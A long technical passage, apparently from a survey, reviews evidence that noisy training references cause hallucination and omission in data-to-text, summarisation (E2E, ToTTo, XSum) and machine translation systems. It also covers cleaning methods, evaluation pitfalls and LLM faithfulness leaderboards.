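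They also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set, which cut the number of training texts from 42,061 to 33,525. But the number of distinct inputs rose from 4,862 to 8,362, because texts that had shared an input now often had different ones.

### What the cleaning changed

Dušek and colleagues trained two kinds of network, TGen and SC-LSTM, on the original and the cleaned data, with five runs of each. TGen, the baseline system in a public competition on E2E, is a standard recurrent network with an optional reranker. The reranker takes several candidate descriptions, estimates which slots each one mentions, and picks the one that best matches the input. SC-LSTM has gates inside the network that learn which parts of the input to express. The table gives errors as a percentage of slots on the original test set.

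| Network | Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | SER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TGen with reranker | Original | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 |
| TGen with reranker | Cleaned | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| TGen without reranker | Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 |
| TGen without reranker | Cleaned | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| SC-LSTM | Original | 2.79 | 18.90 | 9.79 | 31.51 |
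| SC-LSTM | Cleaned | 3.85 | 17.39 | 8.12 | 29.37 |

With the reranker, cleaning the training data cut TGen's error rate from 4.27% to 0.12%, a 97% reduction. Without the reranker, the reduction was 94%. Cleaning also reduced errors more than reranking did. TGen had an error rate of 0.97% when trained on cleaned data without a reranker, compared with 4.27% when trained on the original data with one.

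Nearly all of the gain comes from fewer missing slots. Added content was close to zero before the cleaning and remained so, falling from 0.14% to 0.10% with the reranker and rising from 0.06% to 0.20% without it (from about 3 to about 9 of 4,352 slots). The 97% is therefore a cut in omissions, and citing it as a cut in hallucination would be a mistake. A manual check of 100 outputs from TGen with the reranker found the same pattern. TGen missed 22 slots when trained on the original data and none when trained on the cleaned data, and neither version added a slot or got a value wrong.

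The same script cleaned the data and scored the outputs, so the scoring could have missed mistakes made in the cleaning. But the manual check of 400 outputs, from four versions of the training data, found that the script had misjudged only two.

Cleaning the same data removed nearly all of TGen's errors but only about 7% of SC-LSTM's, so the share of errors caused by noise depends on the network as well as the dataset. Dušek and colleagues suspect that SC-LSTM performs poorly because E2E requires replacing so many slot values with placeholders.

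### Did cleaning reduce hallucination at all?

The original test set is poorly suited to detecting added content. Its inputs have 6.9 slots on average, and many contain all eight, which leaves no slot for a description to add. Inputs in the cleaned test set average about 6.3 slots, which leaves more slots that a description could add.

Dušek and colleagues also tried two partial cleanings of the training data. One fixed only the omissions, by deleting from each input whatever its text left out, and the other fixed only the additions, by inserting whatever its text added. The next table shows the results for TGen on the cleaned test set, again as a percentage of slots.

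| Training data | Added, with reranker | Missing, with reranker | Added, without reranker | Missing, without reranker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.40 | 3.59 | 0.34 | 9.81 |
| Omissions fixed | 0.37 | 1.40 | 0.43 | 2.84 |
| Additions fixed | 0.05 | 3.23 | 0.02 | 11.58 |
| Both fixed | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 1.31 |

Fixing the omissions reduced total error much more than fixing the additions. On the original test set, it lowered the SER of TGen with the reranker from 4.27% to 0.53%, while fixing the additions lowered it only to 3.09%. Dušek and colleagues write that fixing the omissions reduced both kinds of error, but this is hard to see in the table above. Additions in the output barely changed when only the omissions in the training data were fixed, and fell by about nine tenths when the additions in the data were fixed. Each kind of noise seems to have produced its own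 kind of error, as one would expect if log loss makes networks copy their data.

This is better evidence that noise can cause hallucination than the 97% figure is, but the quantities are very small. Without the reranker, fixing the additions reduced the number of added slots from about 39 to about 2, out of 11,547.

Dušek and colleagues discuss a rival explanation for the gains. The cleaned training set has far more varied inputs, so TGen may have improved just from training on harder examples. They argue against this, noting that cleaning also helped when the test inputs were equally varied.

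That doesn't settle the matter, because the comparison still changes both the accuracy and the variety of the training inputs. Dušek and colleagues return to variety when they try to explain why fixing the omissions helped so much, and they leave separating the two factors to future work. Separating them would require a training set with the variety of the cleaned data and the error rate of the original.

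### Cleaning without hand-written rules

Dušek and colleagues' script depends on patterns written for restaurants. Nie and colleagues cleaned E2E in the same year without such patterns, by training a second network to infer a text's slots.

1. Train the reading network on the original noisy pairs.
2. Use it to produce a new input for every training text.
3. Keep the 40% of new inputs in which the network has the most confidence, and drop individual slots with below-average confidence.
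4. Train the reading network further on these pairs, and repeat from step 2 for five rounds.
5. Use the final version to relabel the whole training set, and train the text generator on the result.

According to a rule-based checker, the share of training pairs with an error fell from 35.5% to 16.3%. The generator's errors fell much more, with a basic network leaving out or contradicting a slot in 69.37% of its outputs when trained on the original data and 2.07% when trained on the relabelled data. (The paper also gives the first figure as 374 outputs out of 630, which is 59.37%, so one of the numbers must be a misprint.) These rates count outputs with any such error, so they are not comparable with the SER. When its results are converted to the same basis, TGen without its reranker made an error in 69.5% of outputs before cleaning and 6.1% after.

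The human evaluation again shows a fall in omissions, and the checker doesn't count additions, although the paper's title refers to "reducing hallucination". Crowd workers judging a sample of 100 found missed slots in 50.65% of cases before the cleaning and 3.36% after. Added slots fell from 4.03% to 2.69% and contradictions from 0.65% to zero, but these changes are too small to mean much in a sample of that size.

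Relabelling had the same side effect as the script. In the sample of original test pairs, no text stated a slot that its input lacked. After relabelling, 5.45% did, because the reading network had failed to extract something from the text. Nie and colleagues also warn that their method needs data with only moderate noise, since the reading network has to learn from the noisy pairs before it can correct them. For very noisy collections such as RotoWire, they expect people would have to do much of the work.

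### ToTTo: changing the texts to fit the tables

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, had people do that work for more than 120,000 training examples. Their program matched tables in Wikipedia with sentences that seemed to describe them. Annotators then marked the table cells that supported each sentence, deleted every unsupported phrase, replaced unclear pronouns with names and corrected the grammar. For example, one sentence said that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title. The table didn't mention the title, so the annotator deleted that claim and kept the part about her races at the 1995 World Championships. Annotators deleted something from 85% of the sentences, and the average sentence length fell from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.

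A network must write the revised sentence from the table and the marked cells. Parikh and colleagues had people judge 500 outputs from each of their two best networks. An output counted as faithful only if the table or one of the references supported everything in it.

| Text | Faithful, all tables | Faithful, tables with unfamiliar headers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human references | 93.6% | 91.4% |
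| Network pretrained on books | 76.2% | 74.2% |
| Network pretrained on books and Wikipedia | 73.6% | 66.6% |

About a quarter of the outputs were therefore unfaithful, although the training references were almost all faithful. Parikh and colleagues call this strong evidence that networks struggle with faithfulness even when their references are clean. Noise left in the references can't easily explain these errors, since the networks' error rate is about four times that of the references. Pretraining on Wikipedia, which contains the original, unrevised sentences, doesn't seem to explain them either, because the network pretrained only on books, whose training data didn't include those sentences, did little better overall.

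This is good evidence against the claim that cleaning is enough. It doesn't show how much the cleaning helped, because Parikh and colleagues didn't train the same networks on the unrevised sentences.

Many of the errors look like misreadings of the table. One output gave Western Province a 17–6 win in a rugby match it had lost, and another gave a motorcycle season eight races instead of six, when the only way to get the number of races was to count rows. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, followed this up on ToTTo's tables about politics. They fine-tuned two sizes of T5, a pretrained network, and found factual errors in 17% of the smaller model's outputs and 11% of the larger model's. A further 36% and 29%, respectively, left something out but contained no factual errors.

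Sundararajan and colleagues traced many of the factual errors to confusing inputs, such as a single cell holding several candidates with their parties and votes, or a marked selection that left out a relevant cell. For a referendum in Minnesota, T5 wrote that 53.84% of voters had approved an amendment, when that was the share who had voted no. After the input was corrected, the same network wrote that the amendment had been defeated. Across 210 samples, such corrections reduced factual errors by 62% for the smaller T5 and 57% for the larger. Since the networks could write correct sentences from clear inputs without any change to their training, bad references can't be the whole explanation for these errors.

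### Large models

Large language models can describe data without fine-tuning on task-specific pairs, which removes one source of noise. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models between one and nine facts at a time and asked for a short text in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian. According to a judge model, the two largest (about 120 billion parameters each) hallucinated in 0.6–0.7% of outputs and missed a fact in 0.3–0.5%. The three smallest hallucinated in 4–13% and missed a fact in 7–10%. None of the nine had been fine-tuned on noisy pairs for this experiment, so the difference must have other causes, and size is the obvious candidate. However, *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (2025) reports the opposite trend, as its title indicates.

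Some of the remaining errors occur when a model replaces facts in the input with true ones from its pretraining text. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately gave the models some false facts, including a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain. Llama 4 Scout was told to use only the input, but it wrote 1620, the real date.

Longer inputs are still difficult. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested models on weather data, phone specifications, ice hockey results, charts and general facts. GPT-4.1, without fine-tuning, made at least one error in 49% of its weather reports, which summarise inputs of about 3,300 tokens. 57% of its phone descriptions contained a statement that couldn't be checked against the input, while only 1% contained one that the input contradicted. These figures depend heavily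 on which model judges the text. GPT-5.1 found errors in 34% of Qwen3-32B's phone descriptions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors in only 10%.

Fine-tuning on clean pairs from other subjects often helped. Song and colleagues used WebNLG, a dataset in which people wrote texts to match sets of facts. Qwen3-32B's errors fell from 0.63 to 0.02 per hockey report and from 2.53 to 1.86 per weather report, but rose from 0.49 to 0.65 per phone description. For a much smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, the same data raised errors per weather report from 6.1 to 16.7.

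They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on two other datasets for comparison. Training on KELM-Q1, in which a program had paired the reference texts with facts, led to more errors and lower coverage than training on WebNLG in most subjects. Training on E2E led to competitive error counts in some of the simpler subjects but much lower coverage, which would be expected if the model had learned to omit facts. The low coverage could also be because restaurant descriptions are poor preparation for writing about other subjects.

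## BBC one-sentence summaries: references that go beyond the article

XSum, a dataset of BBC news summaries, is a better place than E2E to look for a link between noise and hallucination, because its references mostly add information, while E2E's mostly omit it. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* because a program could do well on earlier news datasets by copying an article's first few sentences, and they wanted a task that required rewording. BBC articles open with a one-sentence introduction, usually written by the journalist who wrote the rest. They collected 226,711 articles from 2010 to 2017, removed this sentence to use as the reference, and kept the remaining text as the source. The sources average 431 words and the references 23.

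Cutting the opening sentence from the article creates source–reference divergence. Journalists use that sentence to introduce the people and places in a story, often with full names and job titles, and don't need to repeat these further down. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, give the example of a football story whose opening sentence names Mikel Arteta, who appears only as "Arteta" in the text below it. Without the opening sentence, the source doesn't contain his first name.

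### Auditing the references and four networks

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often the references and the outputs of neural networks go beyond the article. They picked 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five summaries of each, the reference and one from each of four networks trained on XSum. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked unsupported words as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations. They didn't mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word, so the rates are, if anything, too low.

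| Summaries | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Hallucinated but true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| References | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% | not checked |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% | 5.4% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% | 4.6% |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

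One of the articles reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The reference adds that the election is in 2016, which is true but not in the article. The recurrent network called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel is not in the article, which mentions UKIP only as a party whose supporters Goldsmith hoped to attract.

The networks' extrinsic hallucination rates are close to the references' rate, as one would expect if the networks had learned from their training data to add facts. The match need not be exact, because all four networks used beam search, which can make a learned pattern more or less common in the output. The four networks were also within about six points of each other on total hallucination, although they are quite different. But the audit included no network trained on clean references, so it can't show whether such a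 network would hallucinate less.

It also covers test references, while the networks learned from training references. That probably matters little, since Narayan and colleagues split the articles at random. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) used software to find the named entities (people, places, organisations and so on) in the references. They found that 79.0% of the entities in the training references also occurred in the article, compared with 79.3% in the test references.

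Imitation can't explain most intrinsic hallucinations, because the networks misstated the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to the networks' poor understanding of the document. Noise may still contribute indirectly. When Wang removed ungrounded content from RotoWire, networks trained on the cleaned data were also more accurate about statistics that were in the table.

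The annotators then used Wikipedia and web searches to check whether the networks' hallucinated summaries were true. They didn't check the references, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be true. About 93% of the hallucinated summaries from all four networks failed the check, as did about 89% of those from the best network, which was pretrained as BERT. A summary failed if any detail in it was wrong or unverifiable, so the share of individual additions that were false must be lower. But the result fits the weekday example, since the networks learned to add the kinds of facts that journalists add but lacked the journalists' knowledge.

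### Dropping references with unsupported names

Nan and colleagues tested the effect of the noise by removing some of it. They discarded every XSum pair whose reference contained a named entity that the article lacked, ignoring dates, times and numbers because these are hard to match. This reduced the training set from 203,540 pairs to 135,155. They then fine-tuned BART on both versions, with five runs on each.

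When BART was trained on the full data, 93.6% of the entities in its summaries appeared in the article. Training on the filtered data raised this to 98.2%, which cut the share of unsupported entities by about 70%. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference on a scale of 0 to 100, fell slightly, from 45.6 to 45.4. The share of the reference's entities that BART mentioned also fell slightly, from 80.3% to 79.6%.

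These figures come from test articles that passed the same filter, meaning that the journalist's summary used no names from outside the article. The filter may work less well on the other third, where the summary did use an outside name. The measure also does not count unsupported events and descriptions, or names from the article that are given the wrong role.

Sometimes the filtered network avoided a false name by writing a vaguer summary. For an article on a coffee study in Italy and the Netherlands, the original network wrote that people there drink fewer cups than people in the UK, which the article never mentions. The filtered network wrote that the desire to drink coffee "may be encoded in our DNA" and left out all three countries.

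*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) also reports that similar filtering of XSum brought the names in summaries closer to those in the references, raising the score from 63.0 to 66.0, again on test cases whose references used only names from the article. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022), filtering raised the share of supported names on every dataset. The gains were especially large on XSum and a collection of scientific papers, which both had many unsupported names to begin with.

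### Masking and correcting unsupported words

Filtering throws away a whole reference because of one bad name. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, kept the references but skipped their unsupported words. They trained a detector on 2,000 of the summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. It looks at each grammatical link in a summary, such as the one between a verb and its object, and estimates whether the article supports it. They then fine-tuned BART on 50,000 pairs to maximise

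$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i M_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $M_i$ is 0 if the detector flags word $y_i$ as unsupported and 1 otherwise. BART still reads the flagged words as context for later ones, but it gains nothing by predicting them.

Seven crowd workers judged each summary of 50 articles. On average, 46.5% of their verdicts on the masked network were "factual", compared with 37.4% for ordinary training and 39.1% for loss truncation, the method from the section on Gigaword. More than half of the verdicts were still negative, but the detector used for the cleaning missed about 16% of unsupported words, and 38% of the words it flagged were supported. Goyal and Durrett also started from a BART model already trained on XSum's original references.

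Wan and Bansal corrected the references instead. Their program looks for names, numbers and dates that match nothing in the article. If the article contains a similar one, the program substitutes it, so that "Mikel Arteta" becomes "Arteta". Otherwise it deletes the item, along with the words that depend on it grammatically.

They applied this to PEGASUS, a network pretrained to write important sentences that its developers have hidden from a document. This pretraining has the same flaw as XSum, because a hidden sentence may contain facts missing from the rest of the document. Wan and Bansal therefore pretrained a second version, using hidden sentences that an automatic checker was more likely to find consistent with the rest.

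Goyal and Durrett's detector flagged errors in 38.9% of this second version's sentences before it was trained on any XSum references. Fine-tuning on the original references raised the rate to 59.3%, while fine-tuning on the corrected ones left it at 39.0%. Ordinary PEGASUS went from 43.6% to 60.0% with the original references, so noisy fine-tuning removed nearly all the benefit of the cleaner pretraining. Without correction, factual accuracy began to fall after only ten training examples.

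This is strong evidence that noise causes hallucination, because the two fine-tuned networks differed only in their references. Learning the BBC's compressed style is unlikely to explain the rise in errors alone, because the network trained on corrected references learned most of that style too. Its ROUGE-L score, another measure of overlap with the original references, rose from 24.2 to 31.2, compared with 33.0 for the network trained on the originals.

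Human judges saw a smaller improvement. The table shows their verdicts on summaries of 100 articles. FactPEGASUS combines the corrected references and cleaner pretraining with two smaller changes, which barely affected the detector's error rate.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Judged factual | Judged informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, ordinary | 33.8 | 24.7% | 61.3% |
| BART, unsupported words masked | 31.8 | 32.0% | 61.7% |
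| PEGASUS, ordinary | 33.2 | 27.3% | 58.3% |
| FactPEGASUS | 31.2 | 39.7% | 58.7% |

Both methods lowered ROUGE-L by about two points, but the judges found the summaries just as informative. About 60% of FactPEGASUS's summaries still failed the factual check. This result is compatible with the claim that cleaning is enough, because the program corrects only names, numbers and dates and leaves every unsupported event or description in place.

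### Noise or rewording?

XSum requires more rewording than other news datasets, and rewording can itself introduce errors. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the distinct words in XSum's references were missing from the article, compared with 17% for CNN and the Daily Mail. Goyal and Durrett found errors in only 14% of summaries by networks trained on CNN/DailyMail, and most of those errors were intrinsic, whereas 60% of the errors that BART made after training on XSum were extrinsic. CNN/DailyMail's cleaner references could explain the difference, but so could its lighter rewording. Flores and Cohan's cruder check gave a much higher figure for CNN/DailyMail.

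Goyal and colleagues tracked both rewording and errors during fine-tuning, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. They saved each network at ten points and had each saved version summarise the same 800 articles. They expected errors to fall as training went on. On XSum, BART reached the references' level of rewording after a tenth of the training and stayed there, but its error rate kept rising slowly. The later errors therefore can't be a side effect of more rewording. They attribute these errors to the network learning the hallucinations and other quirks of its training data.

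Stopping training early to avoid the problem would mean accepting a lower ROUGE score. BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 to 44.7 over the same period, although some of that gain may have come from reproducing the references' unsupported words. Dropping high-loss tokens, as in the section on Gigaword, improved factual accuracy with little reduction in rewording or ROUGE.

### Are true additions noise?

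All these methods treat any unsupported addition as a fault, but Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) disagree in *Hallucinated but Factual!*. In one of their examples, BART's summary of an article on the migrant crisis names "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", though the article calls him only "Mr Juncker". The added title and first name were correct, and a reader might find them useful.

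Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries that BART wrote after training on XSum. The articles supported 68% of them. Of the rest, 441 were true but not in the article, 421 were additions that were false or unverifiable, and 55 came from the article but were misused. About half of the added entities were true, a much higher share than the 7% or so that Maynez and colleagues found, but Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, where one bad detail could make the whole summary count as wrong, and they tested older networks.

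Many of the true additions seem to come from XSum itself. Cao and colleagues trained one network on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail to fill in missing entities, and found many true additions to which only the XSum network assigned a high probability. In similar training articles, those entities appeared 2.2 times on average in XSum and 0.8 times in CNN/DailyMail. So BART learned some real knowledge from the divergent references as well as a tendency to add information, and filtering out those references removes the source of both.

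Cao and colleagues penalise only false additions. Their classifier estimates whether an entity is true by comparing how likely it is with and without the article. During further training, they reduce BART's reward for entities in the references that the classifier labels false. As measured by the classifier, false entities fell from 17.2% to 9.9% of all entities in the summaries, while true additions rose from 21.4% to 24.0%. ROUGE-1 fell by half a point. This measure favours the trained model because the same classifier guided its training. A separate checker showed a smaller gain in faithfulness, from 34.6 to 37.3.

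Maynez and colleagues also accept additions that are true and improve the summary, though they note that researchers have reached no consensus. The disagreement is about what a summary is for. Background information helps a general reader, but someone summarising a contract or a medical record needs to know that everything in the summary comes from the source. Facts learned in training also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, and a network that learned his title from articles of 2010 to 2017 might well still use it when summarising a story from 2020.

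None of this weakens the case that divergence causes hallucination, since nearly half of the entities that BART added were false or unverifiable.

### Scoring against noisy references

Dhingra and colleagues pointed out that scoring against references that add facts penalises faithful outputs. ROUGE-1, for example, is usually the harmonic mean of the share of the output's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the output. A faithful output leaves out the added facts, which lowers the second share.

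Suppose a reference has 14 different words, one of which is a first name that the article lacks. An output that is identical except that it omits the name scores $2 \times 13/(13+14) = 0.963$. An output with the right name scores 1, and one with a wrong name scores $13/14 = 0.929$. If the network guesses correctly with probability $q$, guessing gives a higher average score than omission when

$$q + 0.929\,(1-q) > 0.963$$

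which is true when $q$ is above about 0.48. A network can therefore be wrong half the time and still do slightly better than one that never guesses. About half of BART's added entities were true, so ROUGE would give it little reason to stop, though a true addition doesn't always match the one in the reference.

In Maynez and colleagues' data, ROUGE-1 correlated at only 0.20 with human judgements of faithfulness. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether the article implies the summary, reached 0.43. They used the classifier to choose the best of the four networks' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the best single network, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Some of that fall is a real loss of quality, because three of the four networks were weaker summarisers. But a drop in ROUGE after cleaning, such as the two points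 in the table above, does not prove that the summaries are worse.

### Summaries by large language models

Large language models can summarise an article without fine-tuning on XSum, although developers rarely publish all their training data. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection tools, runs a public leaderboard for which it instructs models to summarise a passage using only the information in it. An automatic detector then checks the summaries.

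In late 2025, Vectara moved to a new set of more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and technology. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. These rates are far below the 73–79% for networks trained on XSum. The gap is consistent with XSum's references having been a major cause, but it doesn't measure the effect of noise, because the articles and methods of judging differ. The newer models are also much larger, were trained on far more text and were explicitly instructed to stay with the source.

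The rates also depend heavily on the test. On Vectara's older and easier set of articles, OpenAI's o3-mini-high hallucinated in 0.8% of summaries as of August 2025. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a rate of 12.5% for the same model on a mix of summarising and other source-based tasks. Rates for the other models listed range from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

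FaithJudge shows a language model examples of human annotations and has it judge whether summaries are faithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 84% (the average of its accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on hallucinated ones) on articles chosen because earlier detectors had disagreed about them. The reported hallucination rates could therefore be quite different from the true ones. For example, if a judge wrongly flagged 16% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would have a reported rate of 16%.

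Noise in training references does not explain the pattern of the remaining errors well. In Vectara's new test, the same models hallucinated more on long articles than on short ones, and more on complex articles, such as a processor's technical manual, than on simple ones.

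## Machine translation: adding wrong sentence pairs on purpose

The XSum experiments worked with noise that was already in the data. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt added noise of their own to a German–English dataset and trained a new network on each noisy version. Translation suits this kind of test because a correct translation says what the source says and nothing more, so there is little dispute about which pairs are wrong. (The section on New York Times summaries covers planted errors in summaries.)

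They looked for two kinds of hallucination. The first, a detached output, is fluent but unrelated to its source. For example, one of their networks translated a German sentence about rigorous controls as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". The second, a looping output, repeats the same few words.

### Four patterns of wrong pairs

The original data were about 160,000 sentence pairs from IWSLT 2014, a collection of translated talks. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong pairs, about 12% of the enlarged dataset, using sentences from a different collection, WMT 2014. They did this in four ways (the examples are invented):

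- Unique sources with unique references. Each of 21,000 German sentences gets a random English one, so "The train is late" might go with "Sales rose in March". Software that lines up the wrong parts of two web pages produces pairs like this.
- Repeated sources with unique references. Each of 21 German sentences appears 1,000 times, with a different English sentence each time. A German menu heading could end up paired with whatever English text happens to be near it.
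- Unique sources with repeated references. Each of 21 English sentences appears 1,000 times, with a different German sentence each time. A website that puts the same English copyright notice under every German article could cause this.
- Repeated sources with repeated references. The same 21 wrong pairs each appear 1,000 times.

Raunak and colleagues expected these patterns to disturb different parts of the network. A translation network has an encoder, which turns the source into a numerical representation, and a decoder, which writes the translation. When one source has 1,000 unrelated references, the decoder must learn to produce 1,000 incompatible translations of the same input, which should make it unstable. When 1,000 sources share a reference, the encoder must learn to represent unrelated sentences alike, which should carry the error into its early layers. Random one-off pairs also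 spread the error widely, while the network can memorize 21 fixed pairs with little effect on anything else. Raunak and colleagues did not examine training closely enough to confirm these mechanisms.

The account of log loss in the section on Gigaword suggests similar results. If a source has 1,000 equally common references, a model fits them best by spreading probability across all of them, and choosing the most likely word at each step may well then produce common phrases that repeat in a loop. If the same reference appears 1,000 times, the model can easily reproduce it exactly.

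### What the networks wrote

Raunak and colleagues tested each network on 21 probe sentences and identified the hallucinations by hand. They also measured BLEU on the ordinary test set of talks.

| Added pairs | Hallucinations, German–English | Hallucinations, English–German | Test BLEU, German–English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 33.65 |
| Unique sources, unique references | 7 | 3 | 33.75 |
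| Repeated sources, unique references | 16, all looping | 10, all looping | 34.03 |
| Unique sources, repeated references | 9, of which 8 copied a training reference | 2, both copies | 33.26 |
| Repeated sources, repeated references | not counted | not counted | 33.89 |

One probe is a German sentence meaning that this is an unpleasant situation we want to avoid in future. The network trained without added noise translated it correctly. The network trained on repeated references produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The one trained on repeated sources produced text about the US that ended with "the world has been in the past".

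In translation into English, repeated sources led to looping on 76% of the probes, and repeated references led to hallucination on 43%. The test BLEU score moved by less than half a point in either direction, so a developer who looked only at BLEU would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The original data and the architecture were the same each time, so these results are good evidence that noise can cause hallucination. The type of error also depended on the type of noise. In both translation directions, exact copies appeared only after training on repeated references, and looping was common only after training on repeated sources.

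The percentages are much less reliable. Each of the 21 probes accounts for 4.8 percentage points, so the difference between seven and nine hallucinations means little. A network that hallucinated on one probe in ten would still produce no hallucinations on 21 probes about one time in nine. Repeated references caused hallucination on 43% of the probes in one translation direction and 9.5% in the other, but one network per condition is too few to tell whether the languages or chance caused the difference.

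Some of the noise also contains the probe sentences. The network trained on repeated sources had seen all 21 of them 1,000 times each, always with a wrong translation, so its failure on them is weak evidence of how it translates other sentences. The network trained on 21 fixed pairs reproduced the wrong references, so there is no count for it. The two patterns with unique sources are a fairer test because those networks had never seen the German probes.

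The probes came from the same kind of text as the noise. All the correct pairs came from talks and all the wrong ones from WMT, so a network could learn to translate talks properly and write almost anything when a sentence looked like WMT. That would explain both the hallucinations and the steady test score. Noise spread evenly through the data might have a different effect.

### Which wrong pairs do the most damage

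*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) had earlier compared more kinds of noise on a larger scale. Khayrallah and Koehn first read 200 German–English sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a collection gathered automatically from the web, and found 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other, and in 4% the text was the same on both sides. They then took clean data of about 83 million tokens per language and added artificial noise equal to 5% to 100% of the clean data. Without added noise, the network's BLEU score was 27.2.

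| Added noise | BLEU, noise at 5% | BLEU, noise at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatched sentences | 26.5 | 25.3 |
| References with their words shuffled | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| References in French instead of English | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| References left in German | 17.6 | 3.2 |

Untranslated references did by far the most harm. When they amounted to 20% of the clean data, 60% of the network's outputs were exact copies of the German source. An older statistical system, which assembles translations from a table of phrases, lost only 0.2 points with the same amount of noise.

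The network copied far more often than its data did, and decoding may be the reason. Suppose that a network starts copying with a probability of 5%. After a few copied words, the rest of the copy is nearly certain, so the whole copy has a probability of about 5%. A real translation can be worded in many ways. If each of the 20 words in the best version has a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence has a probability of only

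$$0.95 \times 0.8^{20} \approx 0.011$$

A search for the most likely complete sentence therefore returns the copy. The same kind of search suppressed noise in the weekday example because the unsupported additions varied, but it amplifies noise here because the noise is predictable. Khayrallah and Koehn cite an experiment in which copies were less than 2% of the training pairs but appeared disproportionately often in beam search output. For the same reason, the search would favour any sentence that a network has memorised, such as the one about the football player.

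Copying the source is a serious failure, but it isn't hallucination, because it adds nothing that the source lacks. The noise that lowers BLEU the most therefore may not cause the most hallucination. Mismatched sentences lowered the BLEU score of Khayrallah and Koehn's network by at most 1.9 points, but the same kind of noise made Raunak and colleagues' network hallucinate on a third of the probes.

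The results with French references support the idea that networks separate noise by subject. Even when half of the training pairs had French references, only 6.7% of the outputs were in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to the French pairs coming from a different kind of text than the test sentences.

Mismatched references appear to lower BLEU less in large pretrained models. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that replacing 40% of the references with unrelated sentences lowered Llama-2-7B's score on English–French translation from 51.95 to 50.37. The score of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, fell from 5.08 to 1.84. Size may not be the only reason, because fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's parameters but only a small added set in Llama-2. The experiment didn't count hallucinations, which can rise while BLEU stays the same.

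Pretraining may protect a model because it leaves little to learn from fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that after fine-tuning on 32 sentence pairs, Llama-2-7B translated in 11 directions about as well as general-purpose chat models, or better. Flawed machine-generated references still made its translations worse, especially in languages well represented in its pretraining data.

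### When a network's output becomes training data

Translation developers often train one network on the output of another. In distillation, a large "teacher" network translates the source sentences in a dataset, and a smaller "student" learns from those translations instead of the original references. In back-translation, a network translates ordinary English text into German, and the resulting pairs help train a German–English system. Any hallucinations in the first network's output become noise in the second network's training data.

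Raunak and colleagues measured this by automatically counting suspected hallucinations. Their program ranked the pairs by how similar the two sentences were in meaning and selected the least similar 1%. From these, it flagged looping translations and translations that appeared with more than one source sentence.

For distillation, each network translated the source sentences of the original 160,000 pairs. The program flagged 41 of the original pairs, 120 of the pairs produced by the network trained without added noise, and 688 of those produced by the network trained on repeated references. The other three noisy networks each produced between 119 and 136 flagged pairs, so only repeated references made distillation clearly worse than it was without added noise.

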